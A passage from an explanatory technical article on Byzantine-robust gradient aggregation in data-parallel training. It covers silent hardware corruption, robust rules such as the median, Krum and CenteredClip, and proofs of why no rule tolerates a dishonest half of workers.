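# Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation and the one-half bound on an adversary's share of compute

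## Data-parallel training and the Byzantine worker

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers at once when some of them may send wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Most of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, and most of the guarantees require that fewer than half of the computers misbehave. This condition is called the one-half bound. Depending on the system, the half is measured in participants or in computing power.

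The problem arises in company data centres, where a few chips among thousands are defective, and is more serious when strangers train a model together over the internet. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) addresses the second case, in which small research groups and volunteers pool their machines to train a model that none of them could afford to train alone. Any one participant can spoil the work of all the others.

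### Stochastic gradient descent and its noise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A second function, the loss, measures how badly the network performs on given data. The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training takes many small steps against the gradient. Each step replaces the parameters x with x − γg, where g is the gradient and γ is the step size.

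Computing g exactly would mean going through the whole dataset before every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate from a random sample, called a batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the estimate from a batch of B examples as

g_B = (1/B) · (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_B),

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i alone. As long as the examples come independently from the same data, the expected value of g_B is the true gradient g, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/B. A batch four times as large halves the typical error. The random variation that remains is gradient noise, and it means that two honest computers with two different batches will report two different gradients.

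### One data-parallel step

In data-parallel training, many workers share out the batch. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe the standard arrangement in their account of the Allen Institute for AI's training software:

1. Every worker holds a complete copy of the model and receives different training examples.
2. Each worker computes the gradient on its own examples, often in several small portions that it adds up.
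3. The workers combine their gradients into one, and every worker receives the result.
4. Every worker applies the same update, so all copies of the model stay identical.

Very large models do not fit on one chip, so the largest runs also divide the model among chips. A "worker" can therefore be a single GPU or a group of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model.

If n workers split a batch of B examples, each computes its gradient from B/n of them, and the variance of that gradient is n times the variance of the average. With 512 workers, the typical error of a single worker's gradient is about 23 times that of the average. Anyone who inspects the gradients one by one for bad ones has to use these noisier vectors. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise grows relative to the gradient as the loss falls, so honest workers disagree more, in relative terms, late in a run than early.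 They proposed their measure of this ratio, the noise scale, as a predictor of the largest useful batch. The evidence for that use is weaker. Tao and colleagues cite direct measurements on language models from 2025 in which the simplified form of the noise scale can be too low by orders of magnitude. The relation between batch size and variance does not depend on that prediction.

There are two common ways to carry out the third step. In the older one, a central machine called a parameter server collects the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, use it as their model. In each round the server sends the current parameters x to all n workers, worker i sends back a vector Vᵢ, and the server computes

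x ← x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The function F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training it is the mean.

The server becomes a bottleneck as the number of workers grows, because it has to receive n full gradients at every step. Most large systems instead use all-reduce, in which the workers average the gradients among themselves. In the variant that Gorbunov and colleagues build on, each worker cuts its gradient into n slices. Worker 1 gathers everyone's first slice, averages them and sends the result back to all, worker 2 does the same with the second slice, and so on. In ring all-reduce, another variant, each worker moves about 2(n − 1)/n copies of the gradient, which is always less than two. For a model with ten billion parameters and four bytes per entry, one gradient takes up 40 gigabytes. With 512 workers, a server would have to receive about 20 terabytes per step, while each worker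 in a ring would move about 80 gigabytes.

The choice between a parameter server and all-reduce also affects security. A parameter server receives every gradient in full, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is honest. In all-reduce, no machine receives all the gradients in full, and workers that may be dishonest do the averaging. A malicious worker can send a false gradient and also return a false average for the slice assigned to it.

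### The Byzantine worker

The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is any departure from the prescribed behaviour. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists it alongside narrower faults, in which a component crashes, fails to answer some inputs, or answers too early or too late. Byzantine failure includes all of these. A Byzantine worker may send anything or nothing. If it sends nothing, the server in the model of Blanchard and colleagues treats the missing message as a vector of zeros.

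Proofs about such workers require assumptions about what the workers know and can do. In the threat model of Gorbunov and colleagues, the attackers know the protocol, the data, the state of the model and the gradients of all honest workers, and they can collude as a single adversary. They lack only the honest workers' private keys and access to the internals of the shared random-number generator, so they cannot forge messages that honest workers sign or predict the generator's draws. The set of attackers stays the same for the whole run, and their share of the workers, δ = f/n, is below one half.

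A guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also covers every weaker one, so the designer need not guess what a particular attacker knows. This makes the assumption useful even though nobody expects a real attacker to know this much. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) assumes the same omniscient adversary, again with fewer than half of the nodes, in a system with no server. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) contrasts the Byzantine model with a weaker one, data poisoning, in which the bad workers may corrupt their training data beforehand but then follow the algorithm.

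Assumptions about the attacker differ between papers. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) let the attacker pick a different set of machines in every round and see the server's random bits. Banning offenders does little against such an attacker, because the next round's offenders may be machines with a clean record. Defences that rely on bans or surprise inspections therefore need to assume that the attacker controls a fixed set of machines and can't see the server's random bits.

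### Honest hardware that behaves like an attacker

A Byzantine worker need not be malicious. A chip can produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and the worker that contains the chip will send the number on as if it were correct.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance training job on around 10,000 GPUs in which such corruption made both the loss and the length of the gradient spike, until engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed the run. The engineers then ran detection software over 35 million GPU-hours of training. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had shown up as visible failures. The errors can be very large. When the engineers repeated a single matrix multiplication hundreds of thousands of times on one faulty GPU, it occasionally returned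 a value close to zero, infinity, or a huge positive number instead of the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰.

Such faults are also hard to diagnose. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, restarted one job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in the first two runs, the third and fourth ran normally, and the loss spiked again in later runs at quite different steps. A defective GPU caused the spikes. They also report that the usual synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices.

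*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's engineers expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that they repeated about 0.25% of training steps because something looked suspicious, and that 6% of those repeats involved genuine hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all training steps.

Most faulty hardware does much less harm than the ByteDance case suggests. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on fifteen defective machines and on healthy ones. The worst machine's error, at its worst step, was about 5% of the gradient's length. Pre-training loss stayed about the same, although the parameters slowly drifted away from those on the healthy machines. The damage was more serious in fine-tuning, where some machines produced loss spikes, a few of which ruined the model.

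Hardware faults are thus a mild form of Byzantine behaviour, because a broken chip does not read other workers' gradients or coordinate with other broken chips. The assumption that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed fits fairly well, since every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed could be reproduced on the same device. It fits less well over long periods, as 40% of the defects in Zheng and colleagues' records appeared only around a year after the hardware went into service. Thirteen bad GPUs are far fewer than half of the roughly 10,000 that a single job uses, and data-centre operators find and remove them. There is a real risk that Byzantine workers will reach one half of the total only where outsiders can join.

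### Why averaging fails

Averaging offers no protection against a Byzantine worker, because nothing limits the size of what such a worker may send. It does dilute small errors, so if one worker in 10,000 is off by 5%, the mean hardly moves.

Suppose seven workers are training a model with a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number. Five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their mean is 1.0. Two Byzantine workers send −100 each, which brings the mean of all seven to (5 − 200)/7, or about −27.9. With a step size of 0.01, the parameter goes up by about 0.279 instead of down by 0.01.

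The attackers can corrupt the mean with a value much less extreme than −100, which is easy to spot among values near 1. Suppose they want the mean to be exactly −1, a step of normal size in the wrong direction. One of them sends 1.0, as an honest worker might, and the other sends −13. The sum over the seven workers is 5 + 1 − 13 = −7, so the mean is −1.

The second attacker did all the work there, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that one attacker is always enough. Their result covers every linear aggregation rule, meaning every rule of the form

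F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

with fixed weights λᵢ that are not zero. The mean is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be whatever vector it wants the rule to produce. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the formula for F cancels everything except U. In the example, with U = −1 and weights of 1/7, the attacker sends −7 − 6 = −13. Adding honest workers does not help, because the attacker subtracts a longer sum. The breakdown point of the mean, the adversarial share at which no bound on the error can be guaranteed, therefore tends to zero as the number of workers grows.

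The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other gradients. Without that knowledge, the attacker could not make the aggregate exactly U, but it could still ruin a training run by sending a vector large enough to swamp the others.

The server cannot set the attacker's weight to zero without knowing which worker is the attacker. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset of the gradients also fails in their model, because the attacker knows in advance which subset the server will choose. The classical remedy in distributed computing is replication, in which every machine does the same calculation and the system accepts the majority answer. Blanchard and colleagues reject it for training because seven workers computing the same gradient would process no more data than one.

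The remaining option is a nonlinear rule, such as the median. The median of the same seven numbers is 0.9, which is a good gradient, but if four of the seven workers had sent −100, the median would also have been −100. Even a better rule therefore has a limit. One question is how large an adversarial share a training run can tolerate, and whether the limit is really one half. The other is what to count when measuring that share. The example uses the share of workers, but on an open network one person can register as many workers as they like (a Sybil attack), so four of the seven workers could belong to four people or to one person with a single computer and four accounts.

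## Aggregation rules that limit outliers

The median of seven numbers resists two extreme values because it depends on the order of the values, not their size. A gradient has millions or billions of coordinates, though, and the median can be extended to vectors in more than one way.

### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat every coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each one:

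[F(V₁, …, Vₙ)]ₖ = median([V₁]ₖ, …, [Vₙ]ₖ).

In the earlier example, with five honest gradients from 0.8 to 1.2 and two attackers at −100, this gives 0.9.

For the trimmed mean, the server chooses a fraction β, drops the βn largest and βn smallest values in each coordinate, and averages the rest. In the example, dropping two values at each end removes both attackers' values along with 1.1 and 1.2, and the remaining three average 0.9. Dropping only one at each end leaves a −100 in the average, and the result is −19.24. The trimmed mean therefore works only if β is at least δ, so the server needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers, which it doesn't need for the median.

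Both rules also help against values that do not look extreme. In one test, Yin and colleagues had 5% of workers train on handwritten digits with false labels, so that a 0 was labeled 9, a 1 was labeled 8, and so on. With plain averaging, the model reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when all workers were honest. With the median, it reached 87.2%.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in space. It is the vector v that minimises the sum of distances

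‖v − V₁‖ + ‖v − V₂‖ + … + ‖v − Vₙ‖.

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the vectors, so every vector pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. Minimising squared distances would instead give the mean, and more distant vectors would pull harder. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, again 0.9. For vectors, it can differ greatly from the coordinate-wise median. Given the three gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which would stop training, while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

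Chen and colleagues use a lemma that shows how the geometric median's protection weakens as the share of attackers grows. If all but a share α of the points lie within a distance r of some centre, the geometric median lies within r × 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) of that centre. The factor multiplying r is 3 when a quarter of the points are bad, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. In their algorithm, the server averages the gradients within each of k groups, then takes the geometric median of the k averages. Averaging reduces gradient noise, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt its group's average, so k has to be more than twice the number of Byzantine workers.

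### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead selected one of the gradients that the workers sent. Two attackers working together can defeat one obvious rule, which is to select the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends −100, and the other sends −15.83, which is then the mean of all seven values. The server selects −15.83 because a value equal to the mean always has the smallest total squared distance.

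Their rule, Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, leaves out the remote vectors. The score of worker i is

s(i) = the sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ,

and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. With seven workers and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours. The scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are all 0.06, those of 0.8 and 1.2 are 0.14, and each −100 scores more than 20,000, because only one of its three neighbours can be the other attacker. Krum breaks ties by worker number, so if the workers are numbered in ascending order the output is 0.9.

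The entries below give each rule's computational complexity and conditions, where d is the number of parameters. The complexities of the median and trimmed mean come from a comparison in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and the other entries come from the papers that analysed each rule.

| Rule | Server's work per step, up to constants | Share of workers its theorem allows |
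|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | n·d | below 1/2, less a margin for sampling and skewness |
| Trimmed mean | n·d | δ ≤ β, with β below 1/2 |
| Geometric median (approximate) | n·d, times logarithmic factors | 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n, for any fixed ε > 0 |
| Krum | n²·(d + log n) | 2f + 2 < n |

All four limits are close to one half, but the theorems have other conditions. For the median, suppose that each of n workers holds m examples. Yin and colleagues require

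δ + √(d · log(1 + nmLD) / (n(1 − δ))) + 0.4748 · S/√m ≤ 1/2 − ε,

where S measures how lopsided the distribution of the gradient is, and L and D describe the smoothness of the loss and the size of the parameter space. The square root has to stay below one half. Unless the logarithm is less than one, that takes more than four workers per parameter, or forty billion workers for a model with ten billion parameters. The median may well work with far fewer, but this theorem does not cover those cases. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition. It does assume that extreme gradients are rarer, and its error bound grows in proportion to d.

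Krum's theorem requires the gradient to be longer than η(n, f) times the noise in one worker's estimate. For seven workers, two of them attackers, η is about 7.3. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and 7.3 × 0.14 is slightly more than their mean of 1.0, so even this tidy example narrowly fails the condition. For 512 workers, 100 of them attackers, η is about 166. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the condition becomes harder to meet late in a run, when the noise is larger relative to the gradient.

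### What counts as robust

Classical statistics had the weak requirement that an estimate stay finite when some of the data were corrupt. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no attacker can influence but which learns nothing. A server that always used one honest worker's gradient would do better, but its updates would be as noisy as that gradient, and the other workers' computation would be wasted. Krum comes close to this when nobody attacks, because it also uses only one worker's gradient.

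The definition that Blanchard and colleagues proposed concerns direction. Let g be the true gradient, F the output of the rule and α an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. The rule is "(α, f)-Byzantine resilient" if, with any f workers Byzantine,

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0,

and if the second, third and fourth moments of F's length stay within a fixed combination of the moments of an honest gradient. The first condition ensures that the average output points downhill at least to some extent, and the second rules out occasional enormous outputs. Together they are enough for a convergence proof. They say little about accuracy, however. At α = 60 degrees, an average output with only 14% of the true gradient's length along the right direction would pass. Nor does the definition require the output to improve when there are fewer attackers.

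Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, replaced it with a condition on the error. Suppose that the honest vectors are independent and that any two of them satisfy E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ². If x̄ is the mean of the honest vectors, a robust aggregator has to produce an output x̂ with

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for every adversarial share δ up to some maximum δ_max, with a constant c that does not depend on δ. When the honest gradients have variance σ², ρ² is 2σ². With no attackers the right-hand side is zero, so the rule has to return the exact mean. It also has to do so when all honest workers agree. Karimireddy and colleagues also show that no rule can do better than an error of order δρ² in general, however many workers there are. Adding honest workers averages out their noise, but it does not remove the bias from a fixed share of attackers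 who hide among them.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, drop the probabilities. Their condition has to hold for any n vectors and for every subset S of n − f of them, since any such subset might be the honest one:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S).

The constant κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. With f attackers among n workers, no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is close to zero for a few attackers and grows without limit as f approaches n/2. Up to constant factors, the proven values are (1 + f/(n − 2f))² for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, 1 + f/(n − 2f) for Krum, and f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the trimmed mean. If the number of attackers among 100 workers falls from ten to one, the trimmed mean's figure drops from 0.14 to 0.01, while the medians' figure drops only from 1.27 to 1.02.

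Allouah and colleagues also found a fix for the other rules, called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself, and then applies the median or another rule. In the example, each of the five honest values becomes 1.0, the mean of the honest five, and each −100 becomes −39.46, so the median is exactly 1.0. The drawback is that the server has to compare every pair of vectors, as in Krum.

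MultiKrum, a simpler repair for Krum, averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it returns 1.0 in the example. Blanchard and colleagues suggested it in 2017 and practitioners came to prefer it, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved it for any f below n/2 in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They define κ* as the smallest κ for which the condition holds and give lower and upper bounds on it. For 100 workers with ten attackers, their formulas put κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90. These ranges overlap, so the bounds alone do not prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, but the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite consistently favour it.

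### Failures with no attacker present

With hardly any attackers, κ is about 1, so the medians may be off by as much as the honest gradients differ from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this happens in practice, and that such rules can fail even when every worker is honest.

In a simple example, an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. The median and Krum both always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are, so their error is as large as that of a worker picked at random.

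The median can differ from the mean even when the distribution has only one peak. Karimireddy and colleagues also consider values from 1 upwards with density 3/x⁴, which has a long tail to the right. Its mean is 1.5, but half of the values lie below the cube root of 2, about 1.26. With many workers, the median is close to 1.26, so an update based on it is about 16% too small, and adding more workers does not correct the error.

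They then trained a model on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with each class half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each used one example per step. Most of the gradients in any step came from the two most common digits, and because gradients for the same digit resemble each other, the rest looked like outliers. Krum and both kinds of median ignored the rare digits and reached about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data that those two digits make up. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, but this is less impressive if the trimming fraction matched the true number of attackers, because there were none and a trimmed mean that trims nothing is just the mean.

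A batch of one example is an extreme case. When a worker averages over many examples, the distribution of its gradient comes closer to a symmetric bell curve, and the gap between the mean and the median shrinks. The term S/√m in the theorem of Yin and colleagues reflects this. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore think medians may be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, but they are more worried about language tasks, where long-tailed gradients are common.

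### CenteredClip

Their alternative, CenteredClip, keeps every worker's vector but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a guess v₀, usually the output of the previous training step, and repeats the update

vₗ₊₁ = vₗ + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − vₗ) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − vₗ‖).

A vector within the clipping radius τ of the current guess counts in full. If a vector is further away, the server shortens its difference from the guess to length τ and keeps the direction. One Byzantine worker can therefore move the guess by at most τ/n per iteration, whatever it sends.

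In the seven-gradient example with τ = 0.5, the two attackers at −100 each contribute −0.5. Starting from a guess of 1.0, the honest differences cancel and one iteration gives 1.0 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Further iterations converge to 0.8, where the honest workers' contributions offset the attackers'. With τ = 2 the estimate converges to 0.2, and with τ = 0.1 it converges to 0.9, the same as the median.

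According to Gorbunov and colleagues, CenteredClip approaches the mean as τ grows and the geometric median as τ shrinks towards zero. A radius in between balances two errors: the attackers can shift the result by about δτ, and clipping distorts the honest vectors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) bounds the second error by using the fact that clipping moves an honest vector x by at most ‖x − v‖²/τ. If the guess v is already within about σ of the honest mean, the average distortion is of order σ²/τ. The sum δτ + σ²/τ is smallest at τ = σ/√δ, where the squared error is of order δσ², as the definition of a robust aggregator requires. With fewer attackers the best radius grows, and with none the rule becomes the plain mean. CenteredClip can therefore avoid the medians' failures if the server has fairly good estimates of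 σ and δ.

One iteration takes work proportional to n·d, the same as a coordinate-wise median, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that one is often enough. The proof covers a much smaller adversarial share than one half. For δ ≤ 0.1 they show that after l iterations

E‖vₗ − x̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)ˡ · 3E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000 · δρ².

The first term is the error remaining from the starting guess. At δ = 0.1 it shrinks by only 3% per iteration, and slightly above that share the factor 9.7δ exceeds one. The constant in the second term is so large that the bound is lower than the expected error of a single honest gradient only if fewer than about one worker in 8,000 is Byzantine. Gorbunov and colleagues add that the proof applies to a two-stage variant, and that the original iteration needs a further assumption about the honest gradients' fourth moments. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023)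 gives a version of the bound without probabilities, with the same limit of 0.1.

Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants and expected that δ_max could move closer to one half. In their experiments, CenteredClip did well far beyond the proved range. They trained an image classifier on 25 workers, of which 5 were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in one, and CenteredClip was the best rule in almost every case. The experiments covered four known attacks, so they do not prove that it would withstand every possible attack.

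### Rules for very large models

When a model has a billion or more parameters, attackers can also combine small changes across many coordinates. Suppose that each coordinate of an honest gradient varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that every attacker shifts all of its coordinates by 0.1. No single coordinate looks suspicious, but over 2³⁰ coordinates, about a billion, the shift has a length of roughly 3,300. The attackers' shifts all point in the same direction, and honest gradients vary by only about 1 along any one direction.

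Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, call a rule weak if its worst-case error grows with √d relative to the honest spread along a single direction, and strong if it does not grow with d. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are all weak. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the unavoidable error of the two coordinate-wise rules at order σ√(δd), against an optimum of σ√δ, when the only assumption about the honest gradients is that their variance in any direction is at most σ². The bounds of Allouah and colleagues contain no d because they use the honest spread over all coordinates together, which can be d times the variance along one direction.

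Under strong aggregation rules, the server finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes those that lie too far out along it, and repeats. For n gradients of d dimensions, earlier versions needed at least n·d² operations, which is infeasible for a model with a billion parameters. They also needed a threshold calculated in advance from clean gradients. RandEigen, proposed by Lee and colleagues, finds the direction with a fast randomised method and replaces the threshold with a convergence check. It needs close to n·d operations, and it ran about 15 times faster than the older filter with 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000.

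The proof for RandEigen requires a corrupted share below 1/12, which is lower than CenteredClip's limit. In tests, RandEigen withstood ten attacks and remained effective at a corrupted share of 20%. It reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. Lee and colleagues caution that RandEigen only limits how far the average moves in each step, so an attack that needs only small shifts could still succeed.

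Memory can also be an obstacle. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) used RandEigen and still had to split large layers into parts. Splitting weakens the guarantee because the squared errors of the parts add up. With 100 parts, the bound on the total error can be ten times as large.

CenteredClip is easier to spread over many machines. Once everyone agrees on a starting guess, or anchor, each worker's clipped contribution depends only on its own vector and the anchor, so a machine can add the contributions one at a time without storing them all. The receiver has to do the clipping, since a Byzantine sender would skip it. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) proves that a rule cannot be broken up in this way without side information such as an anchor. It also introduces a relative of CenteredClip, the Centered Truncated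 Mean, with a constant of c = 10K, where K depends on the quality of the side information. When the side information is good, c is far below 4,000. CenteredClip's single-step guarantee depends on an anchor close to the honest mean, but the usual anchor is the previous step's output, which the attackers may already have shifted.

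## Why no rule survives a dishonest half, and when the limit is lower

The guarantees for the median, Krum and the other rules all have a limit of one half or lower on the Byzantine share of workers. No rule that uses only the gradients can exceed one half. Once half of the workers are Byzantine, they can send exactly what honest workers with a different task would send, and the server cannot tell which half is honest.

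### Two tasks, one set of messages

Suppose that ten workers are training a model with a single parameter x. Workers 1 to 5 send x, which is the gradient of the loss x²/2, so their loss is lowest at x = 0. Workers 6 to 10 send x − 100, the gradient of (x − 100)²/2, and their loss is lowest at x = 100. Five of the ten are Byzantine, which leaves two scenarios:

- Workers 1 to 5 are honest, the right answer is 0, and workers 6 to 10 invented their task.
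- Workers 6 to 10 are honest, the right answer is 100, and workers 1 to 5 invented theirs.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both scenarios, whatever value of x it sends out, so it finishes with the same model in both. A final value of 30 would be off by 30 in one scenario and by 70 in the other. The best compromise is 50, which is off by 50 in both. The attackers can also choose the distance between the two answers. If it were a million instead of 100, the error would be at least 500,000 in one of the scenarios, so no bound on the error can hold.

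Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove this for optimisation problems in general, using only two workers, one of them Byzantine. Suppose some algorithm always returned an answer within a distance ε of the honest worker's best value, x₁. The Byzantine worker takes the honest worker's loss, shifts it sideways by slightly more than 2ε, and behaves as an honest worker with that loss would. Either worker could be the honest one, so the algorithm's answer would have to lie within ε of both x₁ and a point more than 2ε away, which is impossible. The argument works for every ε, however large. It extends to n workers by replacing each of the two with a group of n/2. A Byzantine majority can do the same with some of its members and let the rest send anything.

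The lemma covers deterministic algorithms, but a randomized algorithm would not do much better. In the example, the server has the same chance of ending up near 0 in both scenarios, and the same chance of ending up near 100. These two chances add up to at most one, so in at least one scenario the server fails half the time or more.

The term "breakdown point" comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain usable when some of the data are wrong. Bareilles and colleagues cite a 1983 paper on it by David Donoho and Peter Huber. The same reasoning gives a limit of one half in that field. In a sample of ten numbers, five corrupted ones can form a copy of the other five, shifted by any distance. An estimate that always shifts with the data as a whole can't favour the original over the copy.

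### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The server has only the workers' messages to go on.
2. It does not know beforehand which workers are honest.
3. As far as it knows, both scenarios are possible.
4. It has to return a single answer.

The impossibility does not depend on how much computing power the server has. It still holds in a related proof by Liu and colleagues, which gives the server every worker's complete loss function.

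The premise about messages often fails in data-parallel training, where someone other than the worker may hold the same data. In the example, one reliable gradient at x = 50 would show which half is honest, because it would be either 50 or −50. The server could get that gradient by repeating a worker's calculation or by using a small dataset it trusts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, mention a scheme that uses a trusted dataset and works even with a single honest worker. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, leave methods that rely on trusted data out of their analysis because clean data are often unavailable.

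If the server knew that worker 3 was honest, it could ignore every worker that disagreed with worker 3. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, call an algorithm identity-invariant if its output does not depend on which workers are honest, and they argue that all practical algorithms have this property. A worker's record doesn't reliably show that it is honest, since the Byzantine half can work on its false task consistently from the first step. Digital signatures don't help either, because they prove who sent a gradient but not that it is correct.

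The server might also have reason to rule out one of the scenarios. If it knows that the right answer lies between 0 and 10, it can return 5 and be off by at most 5, however many workers are Byzantine. Limits on what attackers can do have a similar effect, as in the label-poisoning case below. Assuming an honest majority also rules out a scenario. If at most four of ten workers are Byzantine and all honest workers have the same task, then in a split of six against four, the six must be the honest ones. The server can't confirm this assumption from the messages, because six Byzantine workers who agree with each other look just like six honest ones.

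Finally, if a server could return both 0 and 100, one of them would be right. Some methods for a dishonest majority return a list of candidates, but the right one must still be chosen from it.

### The one-third limit in Byzantine agreement

Another well-known limit in research on Byzantine faults is one third, but it concerns the different problem of whether honest machines can agree on a value when there is no server and a Byzantine machine can send different messages to different machines. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) cites a 1986 paper by Fischer and colleagues for this limit.

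Agreement without signatures requires that fewer than a third of the participants be dishonest (f < n/3), and three machines are enough to show why. Machine A sends a value to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received 0, but C reports 1. Either A sent two different values or C is lying, and B can't tell which. If C is lying, B should accept the 0 that the honest A sent. But if A is the liar, C faces the same choice and, by the same reasoning, accepts 1. B and C are then both honest and disagree. The same argument applies to a larger network if each machine stands for a third of the participants.

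Signatures remove this difficulty. C can't forge A's signature, so if B holds a 0 signed by A and C shows B a 1 signed by A, B can tell that A lied. If messages also arrive on time, honest machines can agree on what A announced no matter how many others are Byzantine. The drawbacks, as He and colleagues point out, are that the number of messages grows with the square of the number of workers and that every worker needs an identity known to all the others.

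The two limits are independent. Agreement ensures that all honest machines use the same list of gradients, while the one-half bound concerns what anyone can conclude from that list. A trustworthy server makes agreement unnecessary, since it applies one update and sends everyone the same model. Liu and colleagues note that peers can run any of the server-based algorithms without a server if fewer than a third of the peers are Byzantine. A network with neither a server nor signatures therefore has to meet the stricter one-third limit.

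If some workers cannot communicate directly, even one third may be too many. He et al. consider two groups of n honest workers, A and B. Workers within a group are all connected to each other, but only one link joins the two groups. A single Byzantine worker has one link to each group. Each honest worker holds a number, and the task is to find the average of these numbers. Everyone in A holds 0.

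- In one case everyone in B also holds 0, and the Byzantine worker pretends to be the gateway to another group whose members all hold 1. The true average is 0.
- In the other case everyone in B holds 1, and the invented group holds 0. The true average is 0.5.

The workers in A cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both they have links to one group with 0 and one with 1. Whatever they answer, they are off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases, although only one worker in 2n + 1 is Byzantine. Because the share of Byzantine workers is the wrong measure in sparse networks, He and colleagues instead use the weight that honest workers give to messages from Byzantine neighbours, together with a measure of how well connected the honest workers are. When all workers can reach each other, as in ordinary all-reduce, this is equivalent to using the share of Byzantine workers.

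### What a dishonest minority can still do

When fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the server can limit the damage but can't remove it if the honest workers differ. Suppose ten workers, four of them Byzantine, send one number each, and the server receives six 0s and four 1s. If the 0s came from the six honest workers, those workers agree perfectly, so the definition of robustness that Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing* requires an output of exactly 0. But the honest workers could also be the four who sent 1 and two of those who sent 0. Their mean would then be 2/3 and their variance 2/9, so an output of 0 would have a squared error of 4/9, twice the variance.

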